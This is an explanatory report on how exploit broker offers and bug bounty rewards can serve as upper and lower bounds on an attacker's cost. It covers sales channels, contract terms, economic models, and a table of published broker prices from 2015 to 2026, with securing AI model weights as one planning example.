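# Exploit broker and bug bounty prices as measures of attacker cost

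## What is bought and sold, and what an attack-cost estimate is for

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access to or control of a computer. Software makers pay researchers who report flaws, so that the flaws can be fixed. Governments, spyware companies and criminals pay for exploits to use them, and want the flaws to stay secret. Some buyers in both groups publish their prices, which range from a few hundred dollars for an ordinary website bug to several million for an attack that takes over an up-to-date phone.

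Security planners use exploit broker and bug bounty prices to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to break into a particular product. These estimates are often wrong because planners treat every price as the price of "a bug". Casey Ellis's *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) distinguishes four goods that the trade prices differently: the defect itself, a working component built on it, a complete chain of components, and the access to someone's data that the final customer wants.

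### From discovery to patch

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code in large programs, falling by a factor of ten to a hundred after thorough review. Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had rare access to the records of a private group behind more than 200 exploits. Many bugs don't affect security. Researchers looking for the ones that do often start from a crash, which may not lead to anything usable. Exploit developers gave Ablon and Bogart very different estimates of how many such leads become usable: 0.5 to 1 percent, 15 to 20 percent, and 25 to 30 percent.

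A researcher who can trigger the flaw reliably and demonstrate it in one setting has a proof of concept. A buyer at this stage pays to learn where the flaw is and to get enough evidence to convince an engineer that it matters. Until the software maker issues a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, and people use it for both the vulnerability and the exploit.

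A spy has little use for a proof of concept that works once in a laboratory. The customer will want an exploit that runs quickly on every current version of the software without crashing the target, and will want operating instructions. In the 2019 conference talk *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, the former broker Maor Shwartz listed affected versions, reliability and execution time among the points that a sales contract fixes. His price estimates assumed an exploit that succeeds about 95 percent of the time and takes about three seconds. In the RAND data, 14 percent of the entries never got past the proof of concept.

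On phones and modern browsers, a single exploit rarely gives an attacker full control, because the system isolates each program from the rest. Exploit developers therefore combine several exploits into an exploit chain that does. The most expensive chains are zero-click, which means they work without any action by the victim. Buyers pay for a result on a specified device and for the secrecy of every exploit in the chain, since the whole chain can stop working if one is exposed.

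Even a full chain only gives an attacker access to the device. Someone still has to install an implant, the software that stays on the device and sends data back, and run the servers behind it. One estimate that Ablon and Bogart collected put the price of an implant at $1 million. Some customers instead pay a contractor to carry out the whole break-in. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment that Ellis cites.

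A software update can stop an exploit from working even if it is unrelated to the flaw, so buyers also pay for upkeep. Ellis argues that on the best-defended products, the cost of upkeep exceeds that of discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months, though this is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement.

A vulnerability can stop being secret or usable when another researcher finds it independently (a collision) and reports it, when a victim catches the attack in progress, or when the maker rewrites the code and removes the flaw without noticing it. The exploit lifespan is the time from private discovery until the vulnerability becomes public or the exploit stops working. A publicly known vulnerability is called an n-day. It usually has a fix, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the update, and the vast majority of real attacks rely on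 n-days.

For someone trying to sell a zero-day, though, its value falls suddenly. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Charlie Miller (2007) describes helping an acquaintance sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint. They had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when Miller learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

### The sales channels

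A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays to someone who reports a vulnerability, so that the maker can fix it. The researcher delivers a report with enough evidence to reproduce the flaw, keeps quiet until the fix is out, and normally receives a single payment once the maker confirms the flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that this payment does not buy exclusive access or stealth. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounties for other firms. A few middlemen, the best known being the Zero Day Initiative, buy flaws for defensive use and report them to the maker.

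In hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, contestants win prizes by breaking into a current product in front of judges with a working exploit. The product's maker normally receives the details afterwards, and some sellers object to this. In 2012 the exploit seller Vupen was keeping an attack on Google's Chrome browser for its customers. "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," said Vupen's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, as the digital-rights group EFF reported.

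An exploit broker is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. Some who call themselves brokers only arrange the sale. Shwartz, for example, charged the client a fee on top of the price, 17 percent for companies and 15 percent for governments. Others buy the exploit outright and resell it to several clients, or charge clients a subscription. The researcher must hand over a finished exploit and usually all rights to it. Brokers accept few submissions. In *Shaping The Future of the 0Day Market*, a 2021 talk on behalf of the broker Crowdfense, Zapparoli Manzoni said only a few zero-days were good enough for its customers.

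Payment comes in stages because neither side can safely go first. A seller who shows the exploit has given it away, and a buyer who pays for exclusivity can't remove the seller's knowledge of it. Miller described both problems in 2007. According to Shwartz, the two sides usually sign a contract first, and the client then has about 14 days, or 21 if questions come up, to test the exploit and reject it if it falls short. The client pays nothing in advance and, in deals under about $100,000, usually pays the whole sum after the test. In larger deals, as Ellis describes Shwartz's terms, the client pays part on validation and the rest over three to six months. If the maker patches the flaw, the seller may have to supply a replacement.

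Follow-on support for an exploit costs extra. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. His contracts combined an initial payment with periodic payments for support, according to the US Department of Justice.

A figure on a broker's public list is an offer price, which is what a buyer says it will pay, usually as a maximum and subject to conditions. The paid price is the amount the buyer actually pays in a completed sale, and it can be far lower.

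Established developers often sell directly to a government or its contractors rather than through a broker, which gives them more say over where the exploit ends up. A former broker told Ablon and Bogart that "there is no money or future in being a broker." That no longer looks right, since Zapparoli Manzoni put Crowdfense's spending on its public buying programme at $40 million in under three years, up to the end of 2020. A direct seller may have only three or four customers, who generally insist on exclusivity and sometimes name the exact software and configuration they want to reach. Some sellers keep the rights and lease the exploit instead, typically for two years with an option to renew. One group estimated that half of its finished exploits went unsold, so revenue from the other half had to cover their cost.

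Spyware firms buy exploits from developers and brokers, and sell governments a bundle of exploit chain, spyware and the servers to run it. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) reports that the company was tracking around 40 such vendors. Researchers who sell to these vendors have to meet much the same standards as those who sell to brokers. Governments buy access, often under a recurring licence, and can pay much less than the chain cost the vendor because they share that cost with the vendor's other customers.

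Criminal forums are the least formal channel. A seller posts an asking price, and some forums hold the buyer's money until the exploit has been verified. Buyers can't rely on exclusivity, because sellers often sell the same vulnerability many times, as Lamar Bailey of the security company Tripwire said in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*. The exploits can still be effective. Krebs on Security's *Experts Warn of Zero-Day Exploit for Adobe Reader* (2012) reported that in November 2012 analysts at the Moscow firm Group-IB found an Adobe Reader exploit on sale for up to $50,000 that worked against versions to which Adobe had added a new layer of protection.

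### How the prices became public

Hackers swapped exploits long before anyone paid much for them. Netscape offered $1,000 for bugs in 1995, and by the mid-2000s the security company iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative were openly buying flaws for roughly $2,000 to $10,000. Private buyers paid more. In 2006 Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, sold a flaw in a common Linux program to a government buyer for $50,000 and had no way of telling whether it was worth ten times that. The prices he could gather for his paper ranged from $500 to $250,000, and he concluded that a fair price for an Internet Explorer exploit alone might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000.

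In March 2012 the journalist Andy Greenberg published the first widely read price list, a chart in *Forbes* based on conversations with people in the trade. Jeffrey Walton (2012), in *Shopping For Zero-Days*, copied the article's text to a security mailing list. The range for Adobe Reader was $5,000 to $30,000, well below what criminals were asking that November, and the range for Apple's iOS was $100,000 to $250,000, as Sadauskas reported in *Zero-day exploit black market booming*. The range for Windows was $60,000 to $120,000. Each price assumed that the sale was exclusive, that the software was the newest version and that its maker didn't know about the flaw. Some buyers paid in instalments that depended on the flaw staying unpatched.

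The chart is less reliable than its fame suggests. Greenberg's main example, a $250,000 iOS sale to a US government contractor, relies on the account of the broker, who took 15 percent of the price. Jericho (2013), in *The curiously creeping value of the iOS vulnerability…*, noted how much brokers depend on the perceived value of what they sell. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts evidence into eight grades and puts the chart in the lowest, below brokers' own offers. Brokers' offers became public in November 2015, when the broker Zerodium put a price list online. Bekrar had founded Zerodium that July, as Vupen was closing. Vupen had written its own exploits, but Zerodium also bought them from outsiders, according to SecurityWeek, so it had a reason to advertise. The list ran from $5,000 for an attack on a WordPress website, as BetaNews' *Zerodium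 reveals price list for zero-day exploits* (2015) reported, to $500,000 for one on iOS.

### What a dollar figure is for

The work factor of a defence is the money, time and skill that an attacker must spend to defeat it. Safe makers have long used this measure to sell their products. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that the door resisted experts with tools for fifteen minutes. Software has no such rating, and exploit prices are among the few public numbers that approximate one.

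A company that trains AI models needs to protect the model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions on its use. No defence stops everybody, so the defender has to decide which attackers to stop. One way to describe those attackers is by how much they can spend, from a lone amateur to a state intelligence service. A work factor in dollars can be compared directly with those budgets.

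In an invented example, the cheapest way to get the weights is through an engineer's browser and costs $2 million, which an attacker with $20 million can afford and one with $200,000 cannot. A new security measure that doubles the cost of that route would not change whether either attacker can afford it. An attack-cost estimate lets the company see this before paying for the measure.

The cheapest attack may not involve buying an exploit. An attacker who can get an employee's password for $500 has no reason to buy a browser exploit, and Ellis lists stolen credentials, recruited insiders and compromised suppliers among the substitutes that a rational buyer considers.

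An attacker who can afford the advertised price may still find no seller without the right contacts. Ellis, drawing on an interview with the exploit developer Mark Dowd, reports that Dowd's former company took new customers only on the recommendation of existing ones. A state with its own research teams does not need to buy exploits. It instead bears a production cost that no broker's list gives: the expected cost of finding a vulnerability and building the exploit, including failed attempts.

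## What a price can prove about an attacker's cost

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring the security of software by the market price of a new flaw in it. The proposal built on earlier work, including the security company RSA's offer of up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys of its encryption system, and Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram's 2000 proposal for a vulnerability market that would run on government-issued credits. Schechter defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. This is a work factor with time and skill converted into money. Cryptographers already judged ciphers this way, by adding up what an adversary would spend using the cheapest equipment and the best known method. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) also mentions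 banking standards that set a minimum cost for compromising a card terminal.

Nobody can do that sum for a web browser, because the cost depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. Schechter proposed offering money and seeing who came forward. Suppose a company wants to show that its product is safer than a rival's. It first offers a reward for a working exploit against the rival's product. If someone accepts, a criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same money, so the cost to break the rival's product is no higher than the reward. The company then offers a reward for every new vulnerability in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone able to find another for less than the reward would have done so, so the cost to break the company's product is at least that amount. If the second reward is higher than the first, the company has shown that its product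 is safer, at least until the rival fixes the flaw.

People who use exploit prices still treat a sale price as a ceiling on the attacker's cost and an unclaimed reward as a floor. Both inferences can be sound, but each depends on who can buy and who is willing to sell.

### Deriving the two bounds

Let c be the cost of one attempt to find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it, and q the chance that the attempt succeeds. On average it takes 1/q attempts to get one exploit, so the production cost is c/q. If an attempt costs $60,000 and one in four succeeds, the production cost is $240,000. A seller who expects to earn less than that per exploit will eventually find other work. A buyer will pay at most v, the value of the exploit to that buyer. A lasting trade therefore needs a price p that satisfies

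c/q ≤ p ≤ v

Suppose v is $1.5 million and the two sides settle on $1 million. Any attacker who can buy on the same terms can then get the exploit for $1 million, so the price is an upper bound on that attacker's cost. An attacker with a research team as good as the seller's can build the exploit for $240,000 on average. A planner who treated the price as the cost would overstate this attacker's work factor about fourfold.

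A sale price can also understate an attacker's cost. If no seller will deal with an attacker, the attacker has to build the exploit, perhaps with a weaker team. If that team succeeds in only one attempt in twenty, producing the exploit costs $1.2 million, more than the sale price.

An average cost also leaves out the risk that every attempt fails. If one failure doesn't make the next more likely, an attacker with $240,000, enough for four attempts, has a 68 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁴). A 90 percent chance takes eight attempts and $480,000. Planners who compare attack costs with attackers' budgets should look at the amount needed for a 90 percent chance as well as the average.

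The floor of c/q applies to the seller's business as a whole, not to each sale. Once an exploit is finished, the money spent on it is gone, and a seller with no better prospect gains by taking $100,000 for it. But revenue from the exploits that sell has to cover the cost of those that don't. With these numbers, the exploit developers who told RAND that half of their finished work went unsold would need an average of $480,000 for each exploit they did sell. One sale is therefore weak evidence about production cost, and a long run of sales by the same seller is better evidence.

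### What an unfilled offer shows

An unclaimed offer can give a lower bound on cost. If a buyer offers p for an exploit and nobody delivers one, the people who could have supplied it presumably expected to spend more than p. But *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) points out in a footnote that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because a reward must also cover the finder's risk and the trouble of making the deal. If r is that extra amount, an unclaimed offer shows that c/q + r is greater than p, so the floor on production cost is p − r.

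Suppose researchers want an extra $100,000 to deal with an unfamiliar foreign broker. An offer of $300,000 could then go unfilled even though the exploit costs only $240,000 to produce. A planner who ignored r would put the floor at $300,000, but the evidence supports only $200,000. Part of r comes from legal risk. Miller warned that researchers who sell on the black market risk prosecution, and that even those who want a lawful buyer may struggle to check who the buyer is. Conscience also contributes to r. Some researchers won't sell to a spyware supplier at any price, so for them r has no upper limit. The offer doesn't show what those researchers could build, and a government might employ some of them.

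A better offer elsewhere has the same effect. Ozment noted that a software maker offering a reward will not hear about flaws that are worth more on the black market or that the finder prefers to exploit personally. If a broker pays $1 million for a flaw and the maker pays $200,000, the maker's reward may go unclaimed for years even though researchers keep finding flaws.

Two practical conditions are easier to check. The offer must have been open long enough for someone to do the work, which can take months, and the observer must know that it went unfilled. A broker may leave a price on its website after buying several exploits at or below it, so a posted price proves very little about whether anyone has accepted the offer.

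### Letting the price rise

A fixed reward may be too low to attract any reports, or so high that the software maker overpays for every flaw. Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claimed it, a scheme he developed in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002). After each report, the reward returns to its starting level and begins to rise again. Andy Ozment, then at the University of Cambridge, recognised this as an auction in reverse. In a Dutch auction, the seller lowers the price until a buyer accepts it, whereas here a single buyer raises the price until one of many possible sellers accepts it.

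In Ozment's example, a company sells a product with a starting reward of $250. After 32 days without a report the reward stands at $1,018, and the company tells the trade press. (The text gives the rate of increase as a dollar a day, but the arithmetic uses a dollar an hour.)

The price at which somebody finally claims the reward is evidence of the cost to break, but not an exact measure of it. A researcher who has found a flaw cheaply would like to wait for more money, but another researcher may report it first. Schechter argued that the researcher with the lowest cost can't wait past the price at which the one with the next-lowest cost would find it worthwhile to step in, so the price tends towards the second-lowest cost. The two costs are probably similar for ordinary website bugs, which thousands of people look for, but may be far apart for a phone exploit that only a few teams can build.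 If the best team needs $240,000 and the next best needs $700,000, the best team can hold out for nearly $700,000.

That pressure depends on how often two people find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, had questioned whether some flaws are easier to find than others. If none are, two people will seldom find the same one, and a finder can wait for a higher reward with little risk. Ozment disagreed with Rescorla but accepted that a rising reward might not be useful if Rescorla was right.

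Ozment also pointed out that testers must first learn a product, but only once. Each further flaw then costs them less to find. A team that has spent years on one browser therefore has a lower c than a newcomer, so prices paid to established teams are a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend.

Sellers can also distort the auction. Testers might agree to hold their reports until the reward reaches a certain level, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that the product is secure. Ozment's remedy was to keep the number of testers secret, so that no group could be sure it included all of them. An employee could plant a flaw for an outside partner to report. A tester who has already collected the reward can also sell the same flaw to criminals for use before the fix is ready. Ozment proposed holding back part of the reward if attacks appeared in that period, but this deters only testers who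 would earn less from the resale than they would lose.

Advertising a $20,000 floor can also be expensive, because the company has to pay $20,000 for every new flaw reported. A complex product often gets many reports just after release, when new customers use it in ways that its testers never tried. If the company then withdraws the reward, it loses the evidence for its floor.

### Betting on flaws

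The researcher Rainer Böhme compared several ways of organising such a market, of which Miller lists five: bug challenges with a fixed reward, bug auctions, vulnerability brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. The abstract of *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme's December 2005 talk for the annual hacker congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), describes the existing trade in exploits as "neither structured nor liquid". Anderson and Moore complained a year later that iDefense and TippingPoint, the company behind the Zero Day Initiative, did not publish their prices. Insurance premiums are public in principle, but they don't isolate the cost of breaking any single program, because they depend on the customer's whole network and insurers charge more for the risk that one flaw in a popular product can hit many customers together.

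Exploit derivatives were Böhme's most original suggestion because people can trade them without anyone selling a flaw. Anderson and Moore explain that an issuer sells the contracts in pairs. One pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a vulnerability in a given program by a given date, and the other pays if somebody does. The trading prices reflect traders' shared opinion of the program's security.

A security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat gives an example. Mallory, a bug hunter, reviews a website plugin and charges a user $10 for a promise to pay $100 if a bug turns up within a year. She breaks even if the chance of a bug is 10 percent. Eve, who knows the code better, offers the same promise for $5. Mallory can now buy Eve's promise to cover her own and keep the $5 difference whatever happens. Such trades push the price down to $5 and the implied chance of a bug down to 5 percent.

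The price of a contract that pays out if someone publishes a flaw by a certain date gives the probability of that happening. We can't turn this probability into an attack cost unless we know how hard people are looking for flaws. A 5 percent chance would fit either a well-built program that many experts are studying or a poor one that nobody has examined. If a spy agency buys a flaw and keeps it secret, the contract never pays out, even though the agency can already break into the program.

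The contracts could also provide a lower bound in another way. A researcher who finds a flaw can buy contracts that pay out if one is found, publish the flaw, and collect. At $5 for each $100 contract, 1,000 contracts would bring a profit of $95,000, so the market works like a bounty of that size for as long as nobody claims it. Miller doubted that this would work so smoothly, because if a well-known expert on a product started buying, other traders would notice and buy too, raising the price before the expert had many contracts. Miller thought the larger problem would be attracting enough traders. Sirdarckcat discusses other difficulties, including false rumours, disputes over what counts as a bug, and flaws introduced on purpose.

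### The buyer's gain

Even in a perfectly organised market, the price of an exploit lies somewhere between c/q and v, and v has little to do with how hard the software is to break. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out v for a thief who uses one exploit against a series of victims. Each theft succeeds with probability s and then yields loot L. The thief faces a fine F with probability k. Each use also carries a probability d that defenders discover the exploit and the maker fixes the flaw, which ends the series. The thief can expect 1/d uses, so the exploit is worth

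v = (sL − kF) / d

Suppose a thief is beyond the reach of the law, so the fine drops out of the calculation, and each attempted theft has an 80 percent chance of yielding $100,000. One use of the exploit is worth $80,000, far less than the $240,000 it costs to produce. But if defenders notice one use in ten, the thief can expect ten uses, and the exploit is worth $800,000. A company with only $100,000 worth of data is therefore not safe behind software that costs $240,000 to break, because the thief can also use the exploit against other companies that run the same software. Schechter's original paper allowed for this in a footnote to its example of a system that costs $1,000 to break and protects $100.

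Now suppose the victims improve their monitoring and notice one use in five. The value of the exploit falls to $400,000. If they notice more than one in three, it falls below $240,000 and the thief has no reason to produce it. The software is exactly as easy to break as before and its users are safer, but somebody who watched only the price might conclude that the software had become less secure. *Economics of Software Security*, a 2005 research poster by Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, distinguishes "security strength", the cost of finding a flaw, from "security risk", which also depends on how many adversaries there are and what they stand to gain.

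Schechter and Smith modelled thieves, who stop when they expect to lose money, but spies have other reasons to buy. The blog post *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* argues that the only limit on brokers' prices is what users of exploits will pay, and that these users compare an exploit with bribery, sabotage and human spies, which are all dangerous and expensive. A government that would otherwise spend $5 million recruiting an informant may pay close to that for an exploit that cost $240,000 to build. Mark Dowd said on the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever* that exploits aren't interchangeable like burgers and that their appeal depends on the customer's mission.

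Pesoli and colleagues treat price as a function of utility to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity and other operational demands, legal and disclosure risk, and the available substitutes. Production cost limits the supply of exploits, but in their account it doesn't set the price. If the price of phone exploits doubles, that might mean phones have become harder to break or, equally, that more governments want to break them.

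### A formal model of a perishable secret

Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, ask how a seller could earn the most from a single exploit. They divide buyers into offenders, who want to use the exploit, and defenders, who want to fix the flaw. Any number of offenders can use the same exploit because it is only information. Once one defender has it, the defender fixes the flaw and the exploit becomes worthless to every offender.

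The sale covers a period from time 0, when the exploit is ready, to time 1, when it would have expired anyway. The seller chooses a time in between, t_end, to tell the defenders about the exploit. Each offender gains value from time 0 until t_end, and each defender gains value from t_end until time 1. Offenders therefore bid for a later t_end, and defenders bid for an earlier one.

The seller shows the offenders the full exploit before they bid. They still have a reason to pay, because if they bid too little, the defenders get the details early and the offenders lose the use of the exploit. In effect, an offender pays for a delay in the fix. Guo and colleagues consider a seller who shows offenders the details before they bid, makes honest bidding the best strategy for every buyer, and never leaves an honest bidder worse off. They prove that such a seller loses no revenue by showing all the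 offenders the exploit at the start.

For a simple version they also find the best possible rule. Each buyer's value depends on one number, θ, which the seller doesn't know but believes to follow a distribution with density f and cumulative distribution F. The seller replaces θ with a "virtual value",

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

and sets t_end to favour whichever side has the higher total. The subtracted term keeps bidders from getting the exploit too cheaply when the seller thinks they could afford more.

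An invented case with one offender and one defender shows how this affects the price. Each buyer's value accrues evenly over the period. The seller thinks the offender's value for the whole period is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the defender's anything from zero to $400,000. A buyer with value θ then has a virtual value of 2θ minus the top of that buyer's range. If the defender bids $200,000, the offender can keep the flaw secret for the whole period by bidding more than $500,000, and pays exactly $500,000. If the seller instead thinks the offender's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million, the price of the same secrecy rises to $1 million, even though the exploit, the software and the defender's bid are unchanged.

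These equations leave out production cost because the exploit already exists when the sale begins. An outsider can therefore learn about v from the model's price, but not about c/q. The model also simplifies the trade in ways that affect the price. It assumes an instant fix, although real n-days keep some of their value. It also assumes that any number of offenders can share an exploit without loss, whereas real buyers usually want exclusivity because each additional user makes discovery more likely.

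### Shared exploits, scarce buyers and untested goods

Resale can push an attacker's cost below the production cost. If a developer sells the same exploit to four customers, each needs to pay only $60,000 to cover the $240,000 production cost. Schechter's cost to break, which counts the expense of discovering and exploiting a flaw, would still be $240,000, but the lower figure is the one that matters to a defender. The price is still an upper bound on the attacker's cost, since a customer on those terms pays $60,000, but it no longer shows how hard the exploit was to make. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, found that exploit-as-a-service, in which criminals pay to use an exploit that others maintain, may allow drastic cuts in development costs. Exploit prices in that market were nevertheless as high as those in legitimate vulnerability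 markets, or higher.

When there are few buyers, bargaining power decides where the price falls between c/q and v. A researcher with a single contact and a flaw that the maker might patch tomorrow has to take what the contact offers. Miller reports that in 2005 someone listed a Microsoft Excel flaw for auction on eBay, and bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing came down. We can infer almost nothing from that figure about the cost of finding flaws in Excel, because the serious buyers weren't bidding on eBay and those who were bidding couldn't check the flaw. In July 2007 a Swiss company tried to solve the shortage of buyers with WabiSabiLabi, an open auction site for zero-days. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reports that researchers and brokers liked the idea of a fair market price but complained that they couldn't tell who was running the site.

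Most sales stay secret, and the known ones are biased toward high prices because brokers gain from publicizing large deals and have little reason to publicize cheap ones. A known sale price is still a valid upper bound on an attacker's cost, but unreported sales may have been at much lower prices.

Buyers who can't inspect an exploit before paying will also pay less for it. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Half the cars in a town are good and worth $2,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay more than the average of $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them, and the price falls towards $1,000. Exploit sellers also risk revealing the flaw when they describe what they are selling. Miller gives the case of a buyer who learns only which versions of a program have a flaw, compares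 their code with that of unaffected versions, and finds the flaw without paying.

A buyer who thinks half of untested exploits don't work will pay at most $750,000 for one that would be worth $1.5 million if it worked. The test periods in Maor Shwartz's contracts remove much of that discount, but only for sellers who trust the buyer enough to hand over the exploit before receiving any payment.

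## Reading the price lists that exploit brokers publish

Anyone who looks up the price of an iPhone exploit will usually find a figure from a broker's list. It is the price the broker offers to pay for one product on one set of terms, so it is more like the top of the salary range in a job advertisement than a share price.

### What one line covers

In September 2019 the American broker Zerodium added this entry to its price list, as reproduced by SensorsTechForum: "$2,500,000 – Android full chain (Zero-Click) with persistence". Journalists quoted it for years.

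Zerodium told sellers that the amount it paid depended on which versions, systems and processor types their exploit supported. Android phones come from many manufacturers and run different versions of the system, so an exploit for a single model would presumably earn less than the listed $2.5 million, even though it is enough for an attacker who is after one person.

The offer was also for a full chain rather than a single exploit. Zerodium's first list, from November 2015, shows roughly how much more a broker would offer for a more complete chain. According to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*, the company offered up to $30,000 for an exploit that ran an attacker's code inside Google's Chrome browser, and up to $80,000 if it also escaped the sandbox, the layer that isolates the browser from the rest of the computer. Brokers abbreviate the first component as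 RCE (remote code execution) and the second as SBX. A third, LPE (local privilege escalation), turns limited access to a device into full control. A headline about a "Chrome exploit" can refer to any one of these or to all three. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, also buys incomplete chains and, according to Security Affairs, promises to price them "proportionally", case by case.

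In its August 2017 price list, Zerodium offered $1.5 million for a zero-click iOS exploit, which needs no action from the victim, and $1 million for one that needed the victim to click a malicious link or open a file, according to Wccftech. Both had to survive a restart, so the victim's action was the only stated difference, and removing it raised the price by half. An attacker who can send the same link to 500 employees doesn't have to pay that premium, because only one of them has to click, so a planner should use the one-click price for that attacker.

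An exploit with persistence keeps its access to the phone after a restart. Without persistence, the attacker has to break in again after each restart, which gives the defender another chance to notice. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites leaked documents in which the spyware firm Intellexa priced persistence as a €3 million add-on. An attacker who only wants to copy one file may not need persistence.

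The line omits several important terms. Zerodium described its listed sums as "for information only" and meant them for reliable, fully working exploits that met its highest requirements. It also considered whether the flaw was in a component that users have by default, and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. Pesoli and colleagues add a low risk of detection to the conditions for the highest prices. Zerodium said it paid between $2,500 and $2.5 million across its whole programme and might pay more for exceptional work, so the listed figure was not a firm maximum.

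Exclusivity is another such term. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Qamar, 2015) reports that Zerodium forbade sellers to resell an exploit or to tell the software's maker about the flaw. Netragard (2010), another American broker, required sellers to transfer all their rights and then paid them in three equal instalments over three months. Zerodium could still share an exploit among its customers, who paid at least $500,000 a year for access, according to its founder, Chaouki Bekrar.

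These terms can change an estimate a good deal. A planner in 2017 might estimate that reading one engineer's iPhone would cost $1.5 million. An attacker who can rely on the engineer to open a link needs only the $1 million product, or perhaps something cheaper if persistence doesn't matter. A government might get the exploit through a $500,000 Zerodium subscription.

### The offers since 2015

Zerodium's early prices rose and fell. It offered $1 million for an iOS 9 exploit during a contest in the autumn of 2015, announced that one team had won, and then went back to $500,000, as The Hacker News reported. It probably lowered the offer because it already had one exploit and a second was worth less to it; iPhones had not become easier to break in those weeks. After Apple released iOS 10 in September 2016, the offer rose to $1.5 million. In January 2019 Zerodium raised payouts across its programme,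 with the iOS offer rising to $2 million, according to Threatpost.

Crowdfense entered the market in 2018 with an offer of up to $3 million, which Apple World Today called the highest public price for such tools. It kept that maximum in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. Its 2024 figures in the table come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and SC Magazine. Its 2026 figure comes from *Edge Under Siege*, a report by TrendAI, the security company that runs the Zero Day Initiative. *Confirmed Historical Prices* is the source for the Russian broker Operation Zero. The last row comes from Krebs on Security (2026).

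| Date | Broker | Product | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | Zerodium | iOS, remote takeover | $500,000 |
| Sept 2016 | Zerodium | iOS 10, remote takeover | $1.5 million |
| Aug 2017 | Zerodium | iOS, zero-click, with persistence | $1.5 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | macOS, iOS, Android or Windows | $3 million |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | iOS, zero-click | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iOS or Android, full chain | $3 million |
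| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click, with persistence | $2.5 million |
| Sept 2023 | Operation Zero | iOS or Android, zero-click full chain | $20 million |
| Apr 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click full chain sent by SMS or MMS | $9 million |
| Apr 2024 | Crowdfense | iOS | $7 million |
| Mar 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram, full chain | $4 million |
| Aug 2025 | Operation Zero | iOS and Android chain | $2.5 million |
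| Aug 2025 | A new startup | Tools that can hack any smartphone | $20 million |
| Apr 2026 | Crowdfense | iOS, zero-click full chain | $7 million |
| July 2026 | IRIS C2 | Not specified | $7 million |

Hardly any two rows describe the same product. The startup's $20 million, for instance, was for tools that work on any smartphone, which no single line on Zerodium's list required.

Secondary reports also contain mistakes. Qamar's article puts Zerodium's first iOS offer at $150,000, while SecurityWeek and BetaNews report $500,000. Crowdfense's $9 million entry is missing from TrendAI's 2026 table, either because Crowdfense dropped it or because TrendAI reproduced only part of the list. An archived copy of the broker's own page is the best check.

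### Who still buys at published prices

Zerodium no longer publishes prices. It took down its website in January 2025 and left a single page with an encryption key. A recent article that gives $2 million as the price of an iPhone exploit may well be repeating a Zerodium offer that no longer stands. Netragard closed its buying programme in 2015, and Exodus Intelligence, a Texas firm that published its own list in 2016, now mainly sells information about n-days, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. For Chinese programmes, TrendAI found prices only on an archived copy of the website of Nvwa, which is now defunct, and it reports that new regulations have hidden most such programmes from the public.

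The main surviving price list is Crowdfense's, which was still online when TrendAI consulted it on 4 April 2026. Besides the $5 million to $7 million for iOS, Crowdfense offered $5 million for a zero-click chain on Android and $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer. An escape from a VMware or Microsoft virtual machine could earn $500,000, and an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet firewall $100,000. Crowdfense listed some network equipment, including products from Ivanti and F5, without a price. ForkLog says the United States regards the company as a lawful contractor, but warns that one public scandal over how a customer used its tools can end that status.

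In February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero's legal entity, Matrix LLC, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, for buying exploits stolen from an American defence contractor. VPN Central's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Operation Zero for Buying Stolen L3Harris Zero-Days* reports that the sanctions freeze any assets they have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with either.

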